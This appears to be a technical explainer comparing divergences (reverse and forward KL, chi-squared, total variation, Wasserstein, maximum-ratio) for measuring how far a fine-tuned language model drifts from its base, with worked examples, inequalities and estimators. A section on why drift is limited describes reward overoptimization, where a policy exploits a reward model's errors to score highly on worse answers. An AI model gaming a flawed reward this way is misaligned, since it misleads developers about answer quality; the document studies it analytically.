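# Which divergence should measure how far a tuned model has drifted from its base?

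## What does it mean to say that a tuned model has drifted from its base?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, as does most of the theory of drift. People who train models by reinforcement learning call this distribution a policy.

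Further training moves a model's probability from some answers to others. The base model, written π0, is the model before this training, and the tuned model, π, is the model after it. Drift is the gap between their distributions over answers. A divergence is a formula that turns this gap into one number, which is zero if the distributions match and positive if they don't. There are many divergences, and two of them can rank the same pair of tuned models in opposite orders by drift.

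The "base" is the model that drift is measured from, and it is rarely the raw model produced by pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) say that the base, π0, is typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The base can also change during a run. The training recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because otherwise the drift term comes to dominate the loss and learning stalls. A drift figure from such a run covers only the training since the last reset.

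### Four ways to tune a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The loss is the average of −log π(y) over the answers y in the dataset, and it has no term involving the base model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out. Developers start from a model that can follow instructions. They gather human judgements on which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model r to those judgements. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Then the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer raises the probability of the high scorers. The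 standard objective subtracts a drift penalty:

average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined below, and β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the base.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Several groups have dropped the penalty in this setting, arguing that models naturally move far from their base when they learn long chains of reasoning, but *Scaling Up RL* reports that keeping it made training more stable.

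Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes straight from preference pairs to the tuned model, with no separate reward model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, set out the trick. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible policy satisfies r(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z, where Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z cancels. What remains is a loss on each pair, with y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one:

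−log σ( β log(π(y₊)/π0(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/π0(y₋)) )

The base model appears only in the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. Nearly every measure of drift is also computed from this ratio.

### Why anyone measures it

The usual reason for limiting drift is that rewards are flawed. A reward model is fitted to approximate human judgement, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Wu and colleagues describe how the policy moves into regions where the reward model has to extrapolate, exploits the errors there, and earns high scores for worse answers. This is called overoptimization, where true quality falls while the score from an imperfect reward keeps rising. Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and maths reasoning that reads well but ends in an extremely wrong answer. Wu and colleagues add that overoptimization can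 happen even with a KL penalty, which is part of why people have started trying other divergences.

Even a perfect reward wouldn't remove the need to keep the tuned model near its base. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to maximize average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. A model that can produce only one sentence is a poor language model, even if that sentence is the best one, and staying near the base is a way to keep its outputs varied.

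Tuning can also damage abilities the reward doesn't measure. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 0.20, to 0.61, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, dropped by about 0.14, to 0.35. Calibration error (the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right) rose by 0.11. With the penalty, the TruthfulQA score barely changed and calibration error rose by only 0.02, but the gain on MATH was half as large. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found more broadly that the loss of old skills rises with the KL divergence between the base and tuned models.

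Drift is also measured outside the training loop. A developer who has tested the base model for dangerous behaviour would like the results to be informative about the tuned model too, and a drift budget, a fixed upper limit on the drift, is an attempt to ensure that they are. An auditor with access to both models wants to know whether a change matters. These uses have different requirements. A penalty has to take little enough compute to estimate throughout training, a budget has to support a guarantee, and an audit metric has to change when, and only when, something bad happens.

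### The likelihood ratio and what can be made of it

For each answer y, the likelihood ratio is w(y) = π(y)/π0(y), the tuned model's probability divided by the base model's. An answer with w = 1 is as likely as before, one with w = 11 is eleven times as likely, and one with w = 0.02 is one-fiftieth as likely. Probabilities sum to one under both models, so w averages exactly 1 over answers sampled from the base model, and some answers can become more likely only if others become less likely.

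Take a prompt with three possible answers, to which the base gives probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The first two are good. The third is rare and bad. Two tuned models have moved away from this base in different ways:

- Model A gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. It has dropped a good answer. Its likelihood ratios are 1.96, 0.02 and 1.
- Model B gives 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. It has promoted the bad answer. Its likelihood ratios are 0.90, 0.90 and 11.

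The formulas below are for one prompt. In practice, people average the result over a set of prompts. The choice of prompts matters a good deal, since a model can barely change on arithmetic but change completely on medical advice. Logarithms are natural, so KL is measured in nats.

**Reverse KL** is KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)), the average of log w over the tuned model's own answers. It is large when the tuned model often gives answers that the base almost never gave. Answers that the base gave but the tuned model now rarely gives have little effect, because the average weights each answer by its probability under the tuned model. Reinforcement learning already generates answers from the tuned model, so estimating reverse KL needs only the base model's probabilities for those answers. The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Lambert describes reverse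 KL as the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

**Forward KL** is KL(π0‖π) = Σ π0(y) log(π0(y)/π(y)), the average of −log w over the base model's answers. It grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for any answer the base model gives falls toward zero. If model A gave its second answer a probability of exactly zero and its first answer 0.99, forward KL would jump from 1.57 to infinity, while reverse KL would rise only from 0.62 to 0.68.

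**Jeffreys divergence** is the sum of the two KL divergences, Σ (π(y) − π0(y)) log w(y), though some papers weight the terms. It penalizes both promotion and loss, but it is infinite if either term is. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with two bell curves where Jeffreys becomes extremely steep even though both terms are finite, which can make training updates too large.

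**Chi-squared divergence** is χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(y) (w(y) − 1)², the average squared distance of the ratio w from 1 over the base model's answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the equivalent form Σ π(y)²/π0(y) − 1, which is the average of w over the tuned model's answers, minus 1. Reverse KL averages log w over the same answers, so an answer that has become eleven times as likely counts as 2.4 in reverse KL's average and as 11 in chi-squared's. Large increases in probability therefore add heavily to chi-squared, while losses add little, since an answer that vanishes adds only its old probability to the total.

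**Total variation (TV)** is ½ Σ |π(y) − π0(y)|. It equals the largest change in the probability of any event, where an event is any set of answers, such as all those that contain a slur. It ranges from 0 to 1 and weights equal changes in probability equally, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. Whether this is appropriate or a serious flaw depends on what the rare answer is.

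**Wasserstein distance** also requires a cost function c(y, y′) for changing answer y into answer y′. A plan P specifies how much probability to move from each answer to each other answer to turn the base distribution into the tuned one. The distance is the lowest total cost of any such plan, min Σ P(y, y′) c(y, y′). If the cost function tracks differences in meaning, the distance is large when tuning changes the substance of the answers and small when it only rewords them.

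**Maximum-ratio divergence**, also called Rényi divergence of infinite order, is log max w(y), the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio over all answers. It depends only on the answer whose probability grew by the largest factor. If it equals D, no answer is more than e^D times as likely as it was under the base model.

The first five of these share one template. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average it over the base model's answers:

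D_f = Σ π0(y) f(w(y))

This is an f-divergence. Since w averages 1 over the base and f is convex, the result can't fall below f(1), which is zero. Wang et al. and Wu et al. tabulate the common choices of f. The five measures differ almost entirely in how fast f increases as w grows and how it behaves as w falls to zero.

An f-divergence depends only on the ratios and the base probability at each ratio, so the meaning of the answers doesn't affect it. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, using the example of naming a picture of a small cat. The reference model outputs "cat", one tuned model outputs "kitten", and another outputs "table". Jensen–Shannon divergence, another f-divergence, puts both tuned models at the same distance from the reference, while a Wasserstein distance based on how much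 the words differ in meaning puts the "kitten" model closer.

### Two models, two rankings

Here are the measures for models A and B. For the Wasserstein row, the first two answers are paraphrases separated by a distance of 0.1, and the third is at a distance of 1 from both.

| Measure | f(w) | Model A (dropped a good answer) | Model B (promoted a bad one) | Further from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
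| Reverse KL | w log w | 0.62 | 0.17 | A |
| Forward KL | −log w | 1.57 | 0.08 | A |
| Jeffreys | (w − 1) log w | 2.19 | 0.25 | A |
| Total variation | half of abs(w − 1) | 0.48 | 0.10 | A |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 0.93 | 1.01 | B |
| Wasserstein | none | 0.048 | 0.10 | B |
| Maximum-ratio | none | 0.67 | 2.40 | B |

Reverse KL, the default, gives the opposite ranking. By that measure, model A has drifted nearly four times as far from the base as model B, even though A is no more likely than the base to give the bad answer and B is eleven times as likely.

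In model A's forward KL, the dropped answer contributes 1.91, and the other terms reduce the total to 1.57. In model B's chi-squared, the promoted answer contributes 1.00 of the 1.01. In model B's reverse KL, the same answer contributes 0.11 × log 11, or 0.26, and small declines in the other two answers' probabilities cancel about a third of that.

Some of these rankings are firmer than others. The chi-squared ranking is close. If model B had raised the bad answer to 0.10 instead of 0.11, with the increase taken equally from the other two answers, its chi-squared would be 0.82 and A would rank as having drifted further. The Wasserstein ranking depends on the distance assigned between the first two answers, which is small because they are paraphrases. If they gave different advice and the distance were above about 0.21, A would again rank as having drifted further. Only the maximum ratio ranks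 B as having drifted further by a wide margin and without extra assumptions.

All seven numbers are correct, and choosing among them means deciding which changes to worry about. Someone who cares about variety should be alarmed by model A, which has almost stopped giving half of what the base used to say. If the third answer is a recipe for a poison, model B is the problem, and a reported divergence of 0.17 nats is a poor warning of it. Inequalities between several of these measures limit how much they can disagree.

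### Which direction is "reverse"?

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the names for the two orders cause a lot of confusion. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), "forward" and "reverse" refer to the order of the arguments when one distribution stays fixed and an optimizer adjusts the other. Forward KL puts the fixed distribution first. For drift, the base π0 is fixed and the tuned model π changes, so KL(π0‖π) is forward and KL(π‖π0) is reverse. Most work on tuning language models follows this usage.

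Many papers don't follow the usual naming and notation, in which KL(π‖π0) is the reverse KL. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls it "forward KL". Li and colleagues call it reverse KL but write the base as the first argument, and only the sum that follows makes clear which quantity they mean. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) call it the "direct" KL and use "reverse" for the other order. Their paper analyses Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and concludes that its penalty essentially acts as the reverse KL. In the more common naming, that is forward KL, so a reader who misses the switch will take the finding to be its opposite.

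The nicknames are also unreliable. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) follows the standard usage and calls minimizing forward KL "zero avoiding", because the adjustable distribution must not go to zero anywhere the fixed one is positive. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the same direction "zero-forcing". The way to be sure of the direction is to check which model's answers the average is taken over. If they are the tuned model's, the quantity is reverse KL.

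### Drift is different from distance to the training target

A second confusion does more damage than the first, because it survives even when everyone agrees on the names. Training with a drift penalty has a known best solution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution is the training target: the base, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take logarithms, substitute into the definition of KL(π‖π*), and the result is

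KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − (average reward under π)/β + log Z

Since Z doesn't depend on π, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). Korbak and colleagues centre their argument on this identity, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) relies on it too. The identity involves two different KL divergences, both with the tuned model as first argument, and people call both of them "the reverse KL". Lambert's chapter on regularization uses the term for each in turn. The KL in the penalty measures drift from the base, while KL(π‖π*) measures how much of the training is left to do.

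Drift and distance to the target behave differently on the three-answer prompt. If the reward scores the third answer 2.5β above the other two, the training target is 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, which is model B. At the start of training, drift is zero and the KL divergence from the model to its target is 0.08. If training succeeds completely, that KL divergence falls to zero and drift rises to 0.17. If the third answer is in fact bad, the model has been perfectly optimized for a wrong reward.

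Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also has a target, which is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Lambert shows that minimizing the SFT loss amounts to minimizing the forward KL from that distribution to the model. This is why SFT is commonly said to minimize forward KL, while reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL. Both divergences compare the model with its target, so neither measures its distance from the base. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty but still drifted less than the SFT runs.

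When a model is fitted to a target, reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" because the model settles on one cluster of good answers, and forward KL "mass-covering" because the model spreads over all of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that these descriptions do not necessarily hold when the KL term is a penalty on distance from the base, because changing the penalty changes the target itself.

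Moving from the base all the way to the target raises the average reward by exactly β times the sum of the two distances, KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*), which is called the Jeffreys divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that holds for any reward and any language model. For model B the Jeffreys divergence is 0.25, so the gain should be 0.25β. A direct calculation gives the same figure, because ten percentage points of probability have moved to an answer whose reward is 2.5β higher. The reward here is the one used in training, so when it is flawed, the score rises by this amount even if the answers have not improved.

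## When do the measures agree, and how do they bound one another?

Models A and B have both moved far from the base, and the measures rank them in opposite orders. When a model has moved only slightly, most of the measures agree up to a constant factor, because every smooth f is approximately a parabola near w = 1.

### Small drift

Take an f-divergence whose f has a continuous second derivative, and expand f around w = 1:

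f(w) ≈ f(1) + f′(1)(w − 1) + ½ f″(1)(w − 1)²

Now average over the base model's answers. f(1) is zero by definition, and the term in (w − 1) vanishes because w averages 1. The average of (w − 1)² is chi-squared, so

D_f ≈ ½ f″(1) · χ²

For reverse KL, f″(w) is 1/w, and for forward KL it is 1/w². Both equal 1 at w = 1, so when w is close to 1, the two KLs are nearly equal. Each is about χ²/2, and their sum, Jeffreys, is about χ².

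*On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) bounds the error in approximating an f-divergence by a multiple of χ². The bound depends on how much f″ varies over the range of likelihood ratios. If every ratio lies between 0.9 and 1.1, reverse KL is within about 11% of χ²/2 and forward KL within about 24%.

Suppose a developer serves model B to a tenth of users and the base to the rest. The bad answer is eleven times as likely under model B as under the base, but across all users it is only twice as likely. Reverse KL is then 77% of χ²/2, up from 33% for model B alone, and forward KL is 62%, up from 16%. If only 1% of users get model B, the bad answer is 1.1 times as likely as under the base, reverse KL is 97% of χ²/2, and forward KL is 94%.

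The expansion also connects drift to the model's weights. If training changes the weights by a small vector δ, then w(y) − 1 is approximately δ · ∇log π0(y), where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Squaring this and averaging over the base model's answers gives

χ² ≈ δᵀFδ and KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π0(y) ∇log π0(y)ᵀ. It describes how sensitive the answers are to a step in each direction. A small step in a sensitive direction can cause much more drift than a large step in an insensitive one, so the plain distance between two sets of weights is a poor substitute for a divergence.

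F takes a lot of computation in a large model. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a training method that avoids it by limiting the variance of the likelihood ratio w directly. This variance is chi-squared, since w averages 1. The paper approximates both KL divergences as half the variance, and Jensen–Shannon as one-eighth of it. Its ratios compare the current model, token by token, with the earlier copies that generated the training data, and most are close to 1. But its plot shows that while the ratios cluster tightly around 1 for tokens the earlier model gave high probability, they scatter widely for tokens it gave low probability, where the approximation is weakest.

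Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, expand KL in log w instead and get half the variance of log w. By their approximation, a small drift budget B limits the root-mean-square of log w to about √(2B). At 0.02 nats that is 0.2, so a typical answer's probability changes by about a fifth. Their proof covers the limit in which log w shrinks toward zero for every answer, and a low KL doesn't guarantee that log w is close to zero for every answer.

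For example, suppose tuning raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales down all the others equally. Reverse KL is only 0.0059 nats. As estimates of it, χ²/2 is 0.50, which is 84 times too high, and half the variance of log w is 0.000024, about 250 times too low. So "small drift" has to mean that the likelihood ratios are close to 1. When they are, choosing among the smooth f-divergences changes little besides the scale. The choice matters once some ratio is far from 1, which can happen while KL still looks negligible.

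### Why total variation and Wasserstein are different

For total variation (TV), f is ½|w − 1|. Wu and colleagues list its slope as −½ below w = 1 and ½ above, so f″(1) doesn't exist and the expansion doesn't apply. TV shrinks in proportion to the change in probabilities, while the smooth divergences shrink with the square of that change. When the share of users who get model B falls from 100% to 10%, TV falls tenfold, from 0.10 to 0.01, and chi-squared falls a hundredfold.

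TV can also rank small changes differently from chi-squared. If the other answers' probabilities shrink by the same proportion, raising an answer's probability from 0.010 to 0.011 gives a chi-squared of about 0.0001, and so does raising one from 0.500 to 0.505. TV is 0.001 for the first change and 0.005 for the second.

Wasserstein distance also shrinks in proportion to the change, provided the costs between answers behave like ordinary distances. The expansion doesn't cover it, because Wasserstein distance depends on those costs as well as on the likelihood ratios.

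### Merging answers never increases an f-divergence

Drift is often easier to measure on labels than on full answers, for instance by using a classifier to sort answers into refusals and non-refusals. Grouping answers this way cannot increase an f-divergence, which is a case of the data-processing inequality. The likelihood ratio of a group is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their base probabilities. Because f is convex, f of that average is at most the average of f over the members' ratios.

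If the two good answers on the three-answer prompt are merged under one label, model A's reverse KL falls from 0.62 to zero, because A gives a good answer 99% of the time, exactly as the base does. Model B's stays at 0.17, because tuning changed the probabilities of both good answers by nearly the same factor. By this measure, B has drifted further than A, which reverses the ranking. Drift measured on labels is a lower limit on drift in the full answers, so a low figure may only mean that the labels omit whatever changed.

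### The main inequalities

Pinsker's inequality converts KL into a limit on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The proof of Pinsker's inequality starts with the event whose probability changed most and groups all answers by whether that event occurs. If the event has probability p under the tuned model and q under the base, a short integration shows that the KL between the two grouped distributions is at least 2(p − q)², which is 2·TV². By the data-processing inequality, the full KL is at least as large. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes for both Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality below. According to Sason and Verdú's *f-Divergence Inequalities* (2015), Pinsker never stated the inequality named after him, and combining two of his bounds gives a constant about 200 times worse.

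At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's limit is 0.1, so no event's probability can have changed by more than ten percentage points. From 2 nats up, the limit is 1 or more and says nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works there:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^−KL)

Sason's method gives a quick proof, using the fact that 1/w equals max(1, 1/w) times min(1, 1/w). KL is the average of −ln(1/w) over the tuned model's answers, so it is the sum of the averages of −ln max(1, 1/w) and −ln min(1, 1/w). Over those answers, max(1, 1/w) averages 1 + TV and min(1, 1/w) averages 1 − TV. Since −ln is convex, KL is at least −ln(1 + TV) − ln(1 − TV), which equals −ln(1 − TV²), and rearranging gives the inequality.

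The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits TV to 0.93 when KL is 2 nats. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out that this bound stays below 1 for any finite KL and is looser than Pinsker's by at most a factor of √2, which it approaches as KL goes to zero. Sason puts the crossover between the two bounds at 1.594 nats, where both limit TV to about 0.89. Because TV is symmetric, both inequalities hold for either direction of KL, so anyone who has both KL values can use the smaller one.

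These limits are often loose. For model A, Pinsker gives 0.56 and the true TV is 0.48, but for model B it gives 0.29 and the true TV is 0.10. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF with delays, uses the lower of the Pinsker limit and a weaker form of the Bretagnolle–Huber limit. In simulations on a benchmark decision problem, TV never exceeded this combined limit, but at small KL the limit was about ten times the actual TV.

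Chi-squared limits reverse KL:

KL(π‖π0) ≤ ln(1 + χ²)

If w is the tuned model's probability for an answer divided by the base's, then over the tuned model's answers w averages 1 + χ² and log w averages KL. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), or equivalently χ² ≥ e^KL − 1. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* claims that the variance of the ratio stays well-behaved where reverse KL explodes because the old model's probability for a token is near zero. The inequality contradicts this claim, because with the old model as the base, the variance is χ², which explodes faster than KL. An estimate of the variance from the old model's samples can look well-behaved only because those samples rarely include the token responsible.

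Chi-squared also limits TV directly:

TV ≤ √χ² / 2

TV is half the average of |w − 1|, and that average can't exceed the root-mean-square of w − 1, which is √χ², so TV ≤ ½√χ². This bound is useless once χ² reaches 4, because TV never exceeds 1. For χ² above 1, a bound in Sason and Verdú's catalogue is TV ≤ χ²/(1 + χ²), which is always below 1.

For Wasserstein distance,

Wasserstein ≤ largest cost × TV

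One valid transport plan leaves the probability that the two models share in place and moves only the rest. The amount moved is TV, so the minimum total cost is at most TV times the largest value of the cost function. For model B, this bound equals the true value, 0.10. For model A, the bound is 0.48 but the true value is 0.048, because nearly all the movement is between paraphrases, which has a low cost. If the cost function has no maximum, as with the number of edits between texts of any length, the inequality gives no bound.

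1 + χ² is an average of w, so it can't exceed the largest w, and ln(1 + χ²) is at most the maximum-ratio divergence. A limit on the maximum ratio therefore also limits chi-squared, reverse KL and TV. It doesn't limit forward KL, because a tuned model can drop a rare answer completely while raising the probability of every other answer only slightly.

### Why the bounds don't run the other way

No function of TV alone can bound KL from above. Suppose that on 1% of requests a tuned model gives a fixed 300-token reply, and otherwise behaves like the base. Suppose also that the base gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.1, so its probability for the whole reply is 10⁻³⁰⁰. TV is then 0.01, but reverse KL is 6.85 nats. Doubling the reply's length at the same probability per token roughly doubles reverse KL, while TV stays at 0.01.

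Sason and Verdú give a partial substitute when the set of answers is finite. They show that KL ≤ 4·TV²/q, where q is the base's smallest probability for any answer. This bound can be informative when the answers are a few broad labels, but for whole answers q is so small that the bound is too large to be useful.

KL doesn't limit chi-squared either. In the earlier example, where an answer rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, reverse KL was 0.0059 and chi-squared was about 1. If the answer had risen to one in a thousand from one in a billion, reverse KL would be 0.013 and chi-squared about 1,000. Each further thousandfold cut in the starting probability adds about 0.007 nats to reverse KL and multiplies chi-squared by about a thousand.

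### Properties that matter when measuring drift

| Measure | Symmetric? | Largest possible value | Triangle inequality? | Infinite when | Can merging answers increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | No | None | No | The tuned model gives an answer the base never gives | No |
| Forward KL | No | None | No | The tuned model never gives an answer the base gives | No |
| Jeffreys | Yes | None | No | Either model never gives an answer the other gives | No |
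| Chi-squared | No | None | No | The tuned model gives an answer the base never gives | No |
| Total variation | Yes | 1 | Yes | Never | No |
| Wasserstein | If the costs are | The largest cost | If the costs obey it | Never, if costs have a maximum | Depends on the costs between groups |
| Maximum-ratio | No | None | Yes | The tuned model gives an answer the base never gives | No |

A symmetric measure gives the same value whichever model is the base. TV is 0.10 when the probability of a bad answer rises from 0.01 to 0.11, and 0.10 again when a repair brings it back down. Reverse KL is not symmetric, and is 0.17 nats for the first change and 0.08 nats for the repair.

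A measure with a maximum is easy to interpret, and no single answer can make it infinite, but it saturates. Once two models rarely give the same answers, TV is near 1, and further drift hardly changes it.

Infinite values can arise in practice. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, but many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. If the base runs with that restriction and the tuned model doesn't, reverse KL between the systems as deployed is infinite, even if the two have identical weights.

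Under the triangle inequality, the distance from version 1 to version 3 is at most the sum of the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Smooth f-divergences can't satisfy this in general, because for small drift they behave like squared distances, so two equal steps in the same direction give four times the divergence of one step.

Reverse KL from the first version to the last can exceed the sum over the updates by far more than a factor of two. If the earlier 300-token reply has probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ in version 1, 0.0001 in version 2 and 0.01 in version 3, reverse KL is 0.068 nats for the first update and 0.036 for the second, but 6.85 from version 1 to version 3. A developer who approves each update against its predecessor, or periodically resets the reference model during training, therefore can't bound the total KL by adding up the figures for each step.

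Total variation does add up this way. If the developer has only the KL figures, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.18 and 0.13 for the two steps, so TV between versions 1 and 3 is at most 0.32. The true value is 0.01. To limit the KL from version 1 to version 3, the developer has to compare those two versions directly or have a limit on the likelihood ratios at each step.

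## How does drift add up over a long answer, and how well can it be estimated?

The three-answer prompt treats each answer as a single choice, but a real model generates an answer one token at a time, and a long answer can contain thousands of tokens. Drift too small to notice at any one token can add up to a large drift over the whole answer, and some measures grow much faster with length than others.

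### From tokens to whole answers

The likelihood ratio of an answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens:

w(y) = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T

Here w_t is the tuned model's probability for token t, given the text so far, divided by the base's probability for the same token after the same text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging that sum over the tuned model's answers gives the chain rule for reverse KL:

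KL(π‖π0) = average over the tuned model's answers of (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T)

KL_t is the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions. The rule is exact, even though each token depends on the ones before it. The same rule holds for forward KL, with the average over the base's answers.

Chi-squared multiplies instead. 1 + χ² is the average of w² over the base's answers, and w² is a product over tokens. If the tokens are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

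1 + χ² = (1 + χ²₁)(1 + χ²₂) … (1 + χ²_T)

Real tokens aren't independent, but if each token's χ² is at most c regardless of the preceding text, then χ² for an answer of T tokens is at most (1 + c)^T − 1.

Over 1,000 tokens, a KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, while a chi-squared of 0.01 per token compounds to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. This comparison understates the gap, because chi-squared is about twice KL when drift is small. A model with a KL of 0.01 nats per token therefore has a chi-squared near 0.02 per token, which compounds to about 400 million.

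For total variation (TV), per-token values give only an upper limit on the drift over a whole answer. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that TV over whole answers is at most the sum of the average TVs at each token. Suppose one model writes the start of an answer and the other finishes it. Moving the handover by one token changes the distribution of answers by at most the average TV at that token, so by the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of these averages. At 0.01 per token, the sum reaches 1 after 100 tokens. TV can never exceed 1, so the limit is useless for answers of that length or longer.

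For the same sum of per-token TVs, the true TV over the whole answer may be far below 1 or close to it. Suppose the base chooses between two equally likely words at each of 1,000 positions, and the tuned model chooses the first with probability 0.51. TV is 0.01 per token and about 0.25 over the whole answer. If the tuned model instead has a 1% chance at each position of using a word the base never uses, TV is still 0.01 per token, but nearly every answer contains the new word, so TV over the whole answer is above 0.9999. KL distinguishes the two cases because it is infinite in the second and finite in the first. In the first case it is 0.0002 nats per token and 0.2 in total, so Pinsker's inequality limits TV over the whole answer to 0.32.

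### What dividing by length hides

Many training logs show KL per token, which makes runs with different answer lengths easier to compare. But averaging can hide a large change at a single token. Suppose the base refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, the tuned model complies 99% of the time, and the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. That token contributes 4.5 nats. If the rest of a 1,000-token answer adds nothing, the average is 0.0045 nats per token, less than half the average for a model that has slightly changed its wording throughout.

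The per-token average also does not reflect growth in length. If tuning makes answers twice as long at the same KL per token, the total KL doubles but the average stays the same.

Dividing each answer's log ratio by its own length and averaging over answers is worse still, because the result can be negative. Suppose the base gives a one-token answer half the time and a 100-token answer the other half, and tuning raises the long answer's share to 90%. Reverse KL is 0.37 nats, but the length-adjusted average is −0.16, because the short answer's negative log ratio is divided by 1 and the long answer's positive one by 100.

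### How many samples each measure needs

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so people estimate drift from samples. For reverse KL, they average log w over the tuned model's answers. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert's lecture on current practice, shows that this takes only a few lines of code. The estimate requires access to both models' probabilities, so an auditor who sees only sampled text needs other tests.

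Estimating forward KL requires answers sampled from the base model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give this as the reason forward KL is rare in RLHF, where the available samples come from the model being trained. This is a modest obstacle for a one-off measurement, because the base doesn't change, so a developer can sample from it once and rescore the same answers under each new version.

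Chi-squared is much harder to estimate than KL. If the changes in the model with 0.01 nats of KL at each of 1,000 tokens are small and independent, log w roughly follows a bell curve over the tuned model's answers, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. A hundred answers are therefore enough to estimate KL to within about half a nat. The chi-squared average, however, depends mostly on answers with log w near 30. Only about one in 250,000 of the tuned model's answers reaches that, so any sample of ordinary size will give a chi-squared that is far too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

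### The k1, k2 and k3 estimators

Three formulas for estimating reverse KL are in common use, and John Schulman's 2020 blog post on the subject popularized their names. Each takes an answer, or a single token, sampled from the tuned model:

- k1 = log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w

k1 is the definition of reverse KL applied to one sample. k3 adds 1/w − 1, which averages zero over the tuned model's answers provided it can still give every answer the base gives. So k1 and k3 both average to the true value. k2 doesn't, though it comes close when the models are similar. k1 can be negative on a single sample, and k2 and k3 can't.

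k3 has a reputation as the best of them because its correction usually reduces noise. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirm this on a small artificial problem. Liu and colleagues object that it isn't true in general, and models A and B bear them out. For model B, which promoted a bad answer, k3 has about a third of k1's variance. For model A, which dropped a good one, k3 has about 90 times k1's variance. The dropped answer turns up in 1% of samples with a k3 of 44, and a batch that happens to miss it gives 0.18 nats instead of 0.62.

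k2 does badly on both models. It averages 0.30 for A, where reverse KL is 0.62, and 0.32 for B, where reverse KL is 0.17, so it even gets their order wrong.

### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training with a drift penalty requires the gradient of the drift, which shows how to change the weights to reduce it. Changing the weights alters reverse KL by changing both which answers the model gives and the log ratio of each answer. Standard training software differentiates the formula while treating the sampled answers as fixed, so its gradient includes only the change in log ratios.

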